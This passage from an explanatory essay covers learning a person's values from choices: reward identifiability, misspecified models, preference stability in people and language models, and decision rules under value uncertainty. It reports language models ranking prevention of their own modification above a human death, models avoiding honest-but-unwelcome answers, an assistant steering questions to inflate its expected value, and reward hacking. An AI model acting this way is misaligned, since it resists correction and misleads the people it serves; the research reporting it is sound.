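If her rewards may change at any time, the problem becomes much harder. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies this case over a fixed period, where one number stays free for each state at each time step, or 2,500 numbers for ten states and 250 working days. The paper narrows the possibilities by looking for the reward function that changes the fewest times. Its algorithm works backwards from the last day and keeps the same rewards for as long as they can explain the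 policy. This provably finds the smallest number of changes, but we have to assume that people's values change rarely, which would be false for someone whose tastes drifted a little every day.

### Different populations, identical choices

We can also fail to identify how preferences vary, even if everybody chooses perfectly. Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, constructed an example with four options. Imagine two offices whose staff rank four lunches as follows:

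| | Half of the staff | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First office | Fruit, cake, soup, sandwich | Cake, fruit, sandwich, soup |
| Second office | Fruit, cake, sandwich, soup | Cake, fruit, soup, sandwich |

When the kitchen offers both fruit and cake, half of each office takes fruit and half takes cake. When it offers only one of the two, everybody takes that one. When it offers only soup and sandwiches, each office again splits evenly. So the two offices produce the same totals for every menu, however long we watch.

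With three options, the choice frequencies from every menu determine the share of people who hold each ranking. For example, the share who rank fruit first, cake second and soup third is the share who choose cake when offered only cake and soup, minus the share who choose cake when offered all three. We can find the share for every other ranking in the same way. Four options have 24 possible rankings and so 23 independent shares, but the menus give only 17 independent frequencies, which are generally too few to determine the shares.

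The kitchen can decide how much of each lunch to prepare without knowing which office it is serving, but an assistant that places individual orders needs to know. If fruit and cake both run out, then in the first office it should order soup for the people who chose fruit, and in the second office it should order them a sandwich. To tell the offices apart, it needs two choices from each person, one between fruit and cake and one between soup and a sandwich.

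If the rankings instead describe one woman whose preferences change from day to day, two choices made on different days are not enough. She would have to make both choices, or give her full ranking, before her preferences change. That assumes she has a full ranking before we ask for it, which a constructivist would doubt.

### When the choice model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the model of how people choose is correct. If the model is misspecified, meaning it leaves out the process that produced the data, more observations can make the answer worse. Bayes' rule increasingly favours the candidate whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies, even if every candidate is wrong. This is how the assistant that ignored the hour became 99% sure, after forty orders, that the woman was indifferent between fruit and cake. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned about such models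 in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the choice model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. For example, under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone who orders fruit on 99.9% of days values it 6.9 units above cake, and someone who orders it on 99.99% of days values it 9.2 units above cake. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in behaviour, which the model might easily get wrong, changes the inferred value by 2.3 units.

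They also found that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if the logarithm of the choice probability curves sharply enough as the reward changes, so that moving away from the best-fitting reward quickly makes the fit worse. For two options, this holds if neither is almost certain to be chosen. When she picks fruit between 10% and 90% of the time, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred difference in reward by at most about 0.1 units. That could still reverse the inferred order of two lunches she values almost equally, but she would lose little from the mistake. The guarantee is less helpful if we ignore the hour at which she orders, because a model with a single rate of 55% is wrong by 25 percentage points in both settings.

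Some wrong assumptions do little harm. If β is 2 and we assume it is 1, we double every difference in reward but keep the order of the options and the best policy. But in their 2024 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate prove that inferred rewards are very sensitive to mistakes about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

The walking example illustrates this too. Suppose she counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value, but we assume γ = 0.9. With the same x = 1.5 and y = −2, her choices show a difference of 0.5 in favour of cake without the walk and 1.0 with it. We can fit both figures exactly, but only by setting y to −1.11. Then the kitchen introduces a cake that causes the same sluggishness on the afternoon she eats it. Fruit is worth 0.5 units more to her than this cake, but we calculate that the cake is worth 0.39 units more than fruit.

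We could have discovered the mistake by testing the model in this third environment before relying on it. The model predicts she takes the new cake 60% of the time, but she would take it 38% of the time. The good fit in the first two environments was no evidence that the discount rate was right, because some values of x and y would have fit whatever rate we assumed.

A similar problem affects a common way of removing the free number for each state. Economists often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, the reward for stopping was assumed to be zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly. They point out that setting each reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes the action always gives a perfect fit.

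### Withholding rewards to expose a bias

An observer can sometimes learn more by changing what happens to a person than by only watching her. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such interventions can reveal that someone misperceives the results of her own choices.

Suppose the woman wants to be alert in the afternoon and is learning from experience whether fruit or cake works better. The observer sees only her orders. In the model, she chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for learning by trial and error. Before each order, she draws a success rate for fruit and another for cake at random from the ranges she considers plausible, then orders the one with the higher draw. She therefore tries both at first and settles on one as she becomes more certain.

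Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed distortion. She registers a good afternoon as good with probability u and a bad afternoon as good with probability v. If a lunch really works with probability μ, she experiences a success rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If fruit works 80% of the time and cake 40%, with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, she experiences success rates of 40% for fruit and 60% for cake, and comes to prefer cake. Someone with accurate perception would choose exactly as she does if fruit really worked 40% of the time and cake 60%. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two people start with the same beliefs, an observer cannot distinguish them by their choices, however many are recorded. In simulations, three methods of classifying users from their choices were right about 50% of the time, as the theorem implies. A simulated observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the users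 apart, so one solution would be to measure how alert she is.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what she already believes. In this model, she always registers a success correctly, but the more confident she is in a lunch, the more likely she is to register its failures as successes. She may then stick with the worse option forever. One simulation with four options measured how much users lost by not always choosing the best one. After 1,000 choices, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

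The observer can expose this bias by withholding rewards. Suppose her experience so far amounts to five good afternoons and one bad one after fruit, and five good and five bad after cake. She orders fruit 94% of the time. The observer then ensures that 16 fruit lunches in a row are followed by a bad afternoon.

| | Unbiased | Registers every failure as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad afternoons she counts after fruit | 5 and 17 | 21 and 1 |
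| Success rate she expects from fruit | 23% | 95% |
| Chance that she orders fruit next | 6% | 99.9% |

Her next order will almost certainly show which kind of person she is. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of withheld rewards can make the error as small as we like, if the bias is strong enough and she is confident enough initially. In a simulation with three options, the two kinds of user were 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds, although the theorem guaranteed this only after 260. A gentler version, which withholds a reward only when the user picks the option herself, took 27 rounds but caused unbiased users 40% fewer failures.

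The bias in that simulation was extreme. By the paper's formula, a user who expected an option to succeed five times out of six would notice only about one failure in 3,600. With weaker biases, the two kinds of user behave more alike, and in some of the simulations 600 rounds were not enough to tell them apart.

Withholding rewards does not always expose a fixed distortion. If v = 0, she registers every failure correctly, so she responds to withheld rewards just as an unbiased person would. This ambiguity does not affect the choice between fruit and cake unless u is also zero, because ν = uμ and the better lunch still seems better. A fixed distortion can reverse her ranking only if v is greater than u. She then registers some withheld rewards as successes, which an unbiased person never does, so the observer has something to detect. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would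 identify this kind of user. They also leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, since their proof that observation fails covers only fixed distortions.

These results rely on the strong assumptions that the observer knows how the user learns, what she believed at the start and which biases she might have, and that she does not suspect any interference. Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people, and they consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and recommend low-stakes tests that use real counter-evidence and have people's consent. In the lunch example, the observer could show the user accurate records of how alert she was after each kind of meal.

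The observer must also know what counts as a reward. If the woman kept ordering fruit through 16 drowsy afternoons because she likes the taste, this test would classify her as biased. The test can detect a mistake in how she pursues what she wants only if we are right about what she wants, and we cannot learn that from her behaviour without a normative assumption.

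## Whether stable values lie beneath the choices

More choices and better experiments can narrow the assistant's distribution only if the woman's answers depend on something that lasts. If they do, her answers should largely agree when someone asks again next month, rewords the question, or asks for a price or a rating instead of a choice. The views described so far imply different patterns of disagreement among her answers.

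If people choose from one set of values with some random error, two answers to the same question should conflict most often when the options are close in value. The conflicts should have no consistent direction and be as common after a month as after a day. If a bias affects choices, answers should shift the same way whenever the same context returns. Someone with several value systems should switch between a few recurring patterns. If people form preferences as they choose, their answers should be consistent within one session or method but conflict when a new question brings other considerations to mind, as happened when people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The view that only choices stable across contexts count makes no prediction, but under it, fewer options can be ranked the more often answers change.

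### A weak preference and none at all

A person has a weak preference for fruit over cake if fruit is slightly better by her own standards whenever she chooses. She can lack a preference because she is indifferent, meaning the two are worth the same to her, or because she has no view and answers only because someone asked. Survey researchers call the second kind of answer a *non-attitude*. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same questions, given months apart, were only weakly related on several political issues.

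Counting choices is a slow way to tell a weak preference from none. She ordered fruit at 55% of the twenty lunches. If that were her true rate whatever the hour, we would need about 780 orders, or three years of workday lunches, for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

Improving one of the options is more informative. If she is indifferent, even a slightly better cake should lead her to choose cake. If she weakly prefers fruit, the cake has to improve enough to outweigh that preference before she usually chooses it. If she has no view and picks at random, improving the cake makes no difference. If she is torn between health and enjoyment, with no common scale for them, she may also keep wavering after a small improvement, but she cares about the choice and would respond to a large improvement.

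### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, 52 people saw six of the choices twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Three of the six were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided the participants, they gave it 86–88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

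The 86% figure makes people's answers look steadier than they were, because it counts whichever answer a person gave more often. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average. Allowing for the reported spread between participants, we calculate that two randomly picked answers by the same person to the same hard choice conflicted about a fifth of the time.

Random error would produce much of this pattern. People changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly on the weights that Boerstler and colleagues had inferred from their choices. The researchers had fitted those weights partly to the answers that changed, which accounts for part of the result. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, inferred the weights only from choices that each person faced once, and found the same relationship among 404 people.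 On one of the hard choices, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste is not a good explanation for the changes.

Some of the disagreement increased with time, however, which random error alone should not cause. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session generally made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. Steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, in which case an assistant should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues concede that a record of choices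 seldom shows which.

Boerstler and colleagues' data also show how much people resemble their earlier selves compared with other people. The researchers fitted models to people's choices and used them to predict every possible choice between two patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the predictions, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on only 88.6%, because 60 choices are too few to recover the rule exactly. The six-point difference between self and others is surprisingly small, partly because the two comparisons used different amounts of data. The researchers trained each model on one session when comparing people with themselves, but on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people. Models trained on less data contain more error, so the comparison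 understates how much people agree with themselves.

### The same content in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They took pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were.

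The second figure is not an error rate, because in 392 of the 673 pairs one request really was more harmful and the scores should have differed. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, which implies 286 gaps of more than 15 points among those 392 pairs, although the total for all 673 is 240. Among the 281 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% had scores more than 30 points apart, which is a more useful figure. But these ratings cover only three different pairs of requests. In one of them, a person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second request for a question about efficiency. The gap would then reflect the rater's understanding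 of reactors, and their view of sabotage could still be stable.

To study the causes, Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as failures of measurement and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was asked to score a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model and gave it 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

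These proportions apply only to cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the causes themselves, without anyone asking the raters for their reasons. They separated the two largest groups by content, counting an unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude and an unstable rating of a controversial answer as a constructed preference. Their finding that the type of content strongly predicts the cause therefore follows largely from how they defined the causes.

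Inconsistency can still affect what a system learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, which would not happen if their errors cancelled out. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, though. The consistent raters may have stricter standards, and someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even if she barely reads the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

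### Asking about risk in different ways

Psychologists measure willingness to take risks by asking people how willing they are, asking how often they do risky things, or giving them tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared 39 of these measures in 1,507 participants. What people said about themselves was only weakly related to what they did in the tasks. But the researchers also found a general factor, a common element in people's statements about themselves and in how often they took real risks. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that among 109 participants who took the tests again six months later, the two scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85.

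Weakly related measures can add up to a stable score. By the standard formula, thirty measures with an average correlation of only 0.15 produce a total with a reliability of 0.84, because their separate errors largely cancel. Single choices would behave the same way if they were noisy signs of a lasting disposition.

Noise alone does not explain why people's stated willingness to take risks correlates so weakly with their choices in tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people. It estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for the reported frequency of risky behaviour and 0.25 for tasks. If stated willingness and tasks measured the same trait, their correlation could reach √(0.61 × 0.25),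 or about 0.39. The correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower.

Averaging more tasks would therefore make the score steadier, but it still wouldn't match what people say about themselves. The tasks may partly measure skill with numbers, or be so tightly structured that people's ordinary tendencies have little influence. People's descriptions of themselves may combine memories of many occasions, which would make them steadier but not necessarily more accurate.

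### Whether abstract values are steadier

If particular choices are unreliable, an assistant might do better to learn broad values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz groups these values under four headings: openness to change, conservation (security and tradition), self-enhancement (success and power) and self-transcendence (concern for others). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses surveys of Germans who were 21 on average in 1990 and in their mid to late forties by 2016. Early on, the correlation between people's scores in successive surveys was about 0.5. By the last surveys, it was between 0.64 and 0.72 for openness, conservation and self-enhancement.

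Correlations are easier to compare if we turn them into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher the first time also scores higher the second time. The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Measure | Correlation or reliability | Chance that two people keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tasks | 0.25 | 58% |
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 71% |
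| General risk factor, six months apart | 0.85 | 82% |
| Broad values, young adults | about 0.5 | about 67% |
| Broad values, by the last surveys | 0.64–0.72 | 72–76% |

These figures do not establish that stability rises with abstraction. The surveys of values were further apart in time than the tests of the general risk factor, and the reliabilities in the first two rows exclude change over time. Measures with several items are also considerably more reliable than single questions. Some concrete behaviour is steadier than any value in the table. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of reported smoking at 0.91, compared with 0.18 for the frequency of behaviour in the ethical domain. Smoking may be steady because it is addictive, so its stability is weak evidence of what smokers value.

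We also can't compare these correlations with the percentages for the kidney choices, because a correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody always chose the same patient, their answers would be perfectly stable, but there would be no differences between people to correlate.

Stable questionnaire answers may also predict a person's next choice poorly. If self-reported willingness to take risks has a correlation of 0.1 with risk-taking in a task, the person who reports more willingness than another takes more risks in the task only 53% of the time. Bagaïni and colleagues cite evidence that some self-reports predict real outcomes, but note that few studies have tested this.

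### Language models under the same tests

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions thousands of times. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. The more capable models were more coherent, and their preferences survived translation, rewording and changes to the option labels. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models.

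Trhlik and colleagues object that these tests changed the form of the question but not the model's task. They had five models make the same kinds of choices, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including human deaths prevented, money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. On average across the models, 60.8% of the outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two of the five settings.

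Yet the average correlation between the rankings in two settings was 0.96, and outcomes moved by only 2.5 places on average. The rankings could change and still correlate this closely because outcomes of similar value changed places, while no setting made nuclear war look attractive. People were likewise more consistent on the easy kidney choices than on the close ones.

Another of their experiments, in which models compared countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy, shows that the changes were not just noise. Changing the task significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of the tests. Paraphrasing the instructions did so in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 5%, about what chance would produce.

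The strength of the preferences varied as well. A fitted utility function implies exchange rates, such as how much money a model would give up to prevent a death. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread would appear even if the setting had no effect, because the highest of five imprecise estimates is always above the lowest, and a ratio becomes very unstable when its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers used a large sum of money as the fixed reference, the highest rate for human lives was still typically 1.89 times the lowest. Some of the changes concern questions that matter for safety. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, compared with two in the video script and none in the other settings.

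These results are evidence against treating a utility function fitted in one setting as a fixed property of the model, but they do not show that the model's preferences change. A person may also argue for different things in a school essay and a Reddit post because she has different readers in mind. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

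Another possible objection is that the models only stated preferences and never had to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Most models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is the Boltzmann rule in other units. Given such a question and an otherwise similar one without that drawback, a model would choose the second about six times out of seven.

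More capable models were also less likely to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For everyday questions, the correlation between capability and how often models did this was −0.67. But several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, as we would expect if they had no view. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based test was no longer significant. For tasks from real occupations, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but the figures that exclude those models are a better test of whether the remaining preferences become more coherent with capability.

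A model can have few preference cycles in one setting and still have different preferences in another. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences depended most on the setting, and those of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, depended on it least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but models could become more consistent within each setting while also becoming more sensitive to the difference between settings.

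### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

To separate random error, dependence on context and the absence of a preference, an experimenter would have to vary the time, the context and the options themselves for the same people. In the lunch example, the woman would order in the evening on some days and at the counter on others, decided at random, with the menu in a shuffled order. On half of the days in each setting, also at random, the kitchen would offer a noticeably better cake. If the improvement is worth one unit to her and β = 1, the explanations predict the following shares of fruit orders:

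| Explanation | Evening | Counter | Evening, better cake | Counter, better cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for fruit, with random error | 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Preference that depends on the context | 80% | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| No view, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Indifference and having no view look identical unless the experimenter offers the better cake. Telling them apart would then take about 140 orders for an 80% chance of success, or about 45 if the improvement were worth two units. Telling the weak preference from indifference would take about 190 orders from the ordinary menu, but an assistant that confused the two would do her little harm. If her orders depended on the context, the experimenter could repeat the test some months later. Finding the same 80% and 30% again would suggest two lasting patterns, while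 new percentages would suggest that she was working out her preference afresh.

The same design would work for people who rate chatbots, and for chatbots themselves. Suppose the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 also rated a rude reply several times. If the rude reply always scored below 10, she would have a clear view of good and bad replies and be unsure only how to score a routine one. If its scores were scattered as widely as the greeting's, her ratings would contain no preference to learn. The experimenter should also ask raters what they mean by words such as "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes it to mean "informative" can pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

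Asking people so often could make them more consistent, if they remember their earlier answers or settle on a rule. Some participants should therefore answer only in the first and last weeks. If those who answered throughout ended up more consistent than this group, the repeated questions would have created some of the stability the experiment was meant to measure.

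## Choosing an action when several value systems remain possible

The assistant has to order lunch long before anyone could finish such an experiment, so it needs a rule for choosing an order based on its current probabilities. Most rules lead to the same choice when one value system is nearly certain. They differ in how they handle unlikely value systems under which a mistake would be very bad, and in how they treat compromises that no value system ranks first.

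### Expected value and the problem of scale

The machine that Dewey proposed in 2011 takes the action with the highest expected value across its pool of possible utility functions:

value of action a = Σ P(U | evidence) × U(a)

The best argument for this rule is that we already treat uncertainty about facts this way, and what the woman values is another fact we are unsure of. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the same rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

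The rule needs numbers that we can compare across value systems. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she values fruit more than cake, and that the right lunch is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. A standing order for fruit has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the assistant should place it. If we multiply the numbers in the value system that favors cake by ten, the same order has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and the assistant should order cake.

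We often cannot tell from her choices which version is right. Under the Boltzmann rule we can infer only βd from them, so a value system with numbers ten times as large and a β one tenth as large predicts exactly the same orders. Fixing β at 1 for both value systems would mean measuring how much she cares by how rarely she makes mistakes. Offering her gambles would not help either, because we would learn only how far soup lies between fruit and cake within one value system. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the same point about two people. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

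A common unit for the strength of preferences would solve the problem. If the fruit-loving woman would queue two minutes longer for her preferred lunch and the cake-loving woman would queue twenty minutes longer, the factor of ten is justified, provided that a minute of queueing is equally unpleasant to both. That assumption is reasonable when the two women are theories about the same person, but riskier when they are two colleagues.

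Without a yardstick for comparing value systems, we can rescale each one's scores by a rule. Range normalisation sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1. With only fruit and cake on the menu, the assistant then follows the more probable value system. Variance normalisation divides the scores by their standard deviation across the menu. The paper on statistical normalization favours this method as the most plausible way to give every person or theory an equal say.

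The two methods can disagree. Suppose that, on a menu of ten dishes, the fruit-loving value system rates fruit and four other dishes at 1 and the rest, including cake, at 0, while the cake-loving one rates cake at 1 and the rest at 0. Under range normalisation, fruit wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Variance normalisation divides the ratings by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the fruit-loving system and 0.3 for the cake-loving one, so cake wins by 1.33 to 1.20. Variance normalisation favours the value system that places value on only one dish.

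Both methods also depend on what else is on offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient animals do. His options have these scores:

| Project | Only humans matter | All sentient animals matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 0 | 20 |
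| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 9 | 15 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | 0 | −50 |

If he gives both views equal weight and rescales the first three projects by range, disease eradication wins with 0.70, against 0.50 for each of the others. Adding the rat experiment, which he would never fund, changes the winner to the cash transfers, by 0.93 to 0.91, because it stretches the second scale so much that the other projects look almost equal on it. He can avoid this by leaving out of the range calculation any option that another option beats on one view and at least equals on the other.

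Even with a correct common scale, a tiny probability can determine what someone should do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about 10¹⁹ are alive, more than a billion for each human. If she thinks there is one chance in a million that an insect's suffering counts as much as a person's, insects should take priority over people in almost everything she does. Philosophers call this *fanaticism* and disagree about whether it is a mistake. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) cites a result by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty that avoids fanaticism is either too timid about small chances of large gains or inconsistent across choices.

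An assistant can also raise its expected value by influencing the probabilities it assigns to the value systems. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, Dewey's machine evaluates each possible future with the probabilities it would hold in that future. Suppose the woman would say yes both to "something healthy?" and to "a treat?", and cake has the larger numbers. A machine that takes her answers at face value then gets the higher expected value by asking about the treat. Applying Bayes' rule correctly removes this incentive, because an answer she would give whatever her values is not evidence about them. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when the problem arises and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

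### Inverse reward design

Cautious rules give extra weight to the value systems under which an action would turn out badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies such a rule to a reward function written by a person. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

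Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function she wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that a designer usually writes a function that works well in the environments she has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the robot earns in training)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training environments contain no lava, so every possible penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour in them. The robot therefore learns a lot about dirt and grass from the reward she wrote, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

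A robot that is uncertain about values acts cautiously only if its decision rule makes it avoid risk. Suppose a shortcut over unfamiliar ground saves time worth +1, and the robot thinks crossing the ground is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10. The average gain is +1, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the shortcut, while a robot that plans for the worst case goes around because it could lose 9.

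The researchers tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate label for each kind of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. The same method handled a simple kind of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but on the test map one of them gave similar readings for lava and the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors indicated.

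In a harder version, each square produced 50 numbers and nothing identified lava. When Alice defined her reward on those numbers, the method still did much better than taking the reward literally. Every method did worse when she defined it on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava square for a target.

### What counts as the worst case

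A worst-case rule needs a fixed point for measuring rewards, and her choices do not determine one. Adding a constant to every reward in one value system does not change her behaviour or which action has the highest expected value, but it can change the worst case. We can add soup, worth 0 under both value systems, to the lunch example with scores of +1 and −1.

| We measure rewards from | Worst case for fruit | Worst case for soup | Worst case for cake | The rule orders |
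|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0 | −1 | −2 | Fruit |
| Soup | −1 | 0 | −1 | Soup |
| Cake | −2 | −1 | 0 | Cake |

Whichever lunch we use as the zero point ends up being chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the same problem and compared several zero points. They got the best results by measuring against the average of what the robot would meet in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. We could instead measure regret, which is how far a lunch falls short of the best one under each value system. Soup then has the smallest worst-case regret, 1 compared with 2 for the others.

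Worst-case rules ignore probabilities, so the assistant would still order soup if it were 99% sure that she preferred fruit. Under these rules, the assistant does nothing when every useful action is bad under some value system in the pool and doing nothing always scores zero. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour that fits a reward function also fits its opposite. If the pool contains the opposite of every reward function, an action worth x under one is worth −x under another, so no action has a worst case above zero and none beats doing nothing. In practice, doing nothing also has a downside, since she would go without lunch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a milder version of the problem, in which their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

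### Averaging the worst few percent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise between expected value and the worst case. They score each policy by

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst 5% of cases)

The cases are reward functions drawn from the posterior, λ runs from 0 to 1, and the 5% can be changed. Brown and colleagues prefer this average to a simple cut-off, such as the return that a policy exceeds 95% of the time, because a cut-off doesn't measure how far returns fall below it.

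In the lunch example, suppose the assistant is 99% sure that fruit is worth +1 to her, with a 1% chance that it is worth −10. Soup is worth 0 either way. On average, fruit is worth 0.89. The worst 5% of cases for fruit consists of the 1% where it is worth −10 and another 4% where it is worth +1, so the average there is −1.2. The assistant orders fruit if λ, the weight on the overall average, is above 0.57, and soup if it is below. Somebody has to choose λ, because the record of her lunches doesn't contain it.

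In the first experiment, a factory could replace parts in ageing machines or do nothing. Doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally ruinous. The factory never replaced anything with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the outcome in the worst 1% of cases.

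In the second, a robot saw one demonstration that kept to white squares and had to decide whether to cut across red ones. Whether its choice looked cautious to an observer again depended on the point of comparison. The robot avoided red at low values of λ when it measured its return against the demonstrator's. With returns measured absolutely, it took a short cut through one red square even at the most cautious setting, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the longer route crossed many of them.

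Brown and colleagues report that their method beat two earlier ones, one that plans for the worst case and one that ignores risk. They compared the methods on the same posterior that theirs optimises, with no true reward function to check against. This shows that their method achieves the balance it was designed to strike, but not that the posterior was right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to problems with continuous states and actions.

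### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers need to be cautious because training favors high-scoring answers, and some scores are high by mistake. If 100 equally good answers have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.5 units on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model. For example, long-winded or exaggerated answers can score well although people dislike them.

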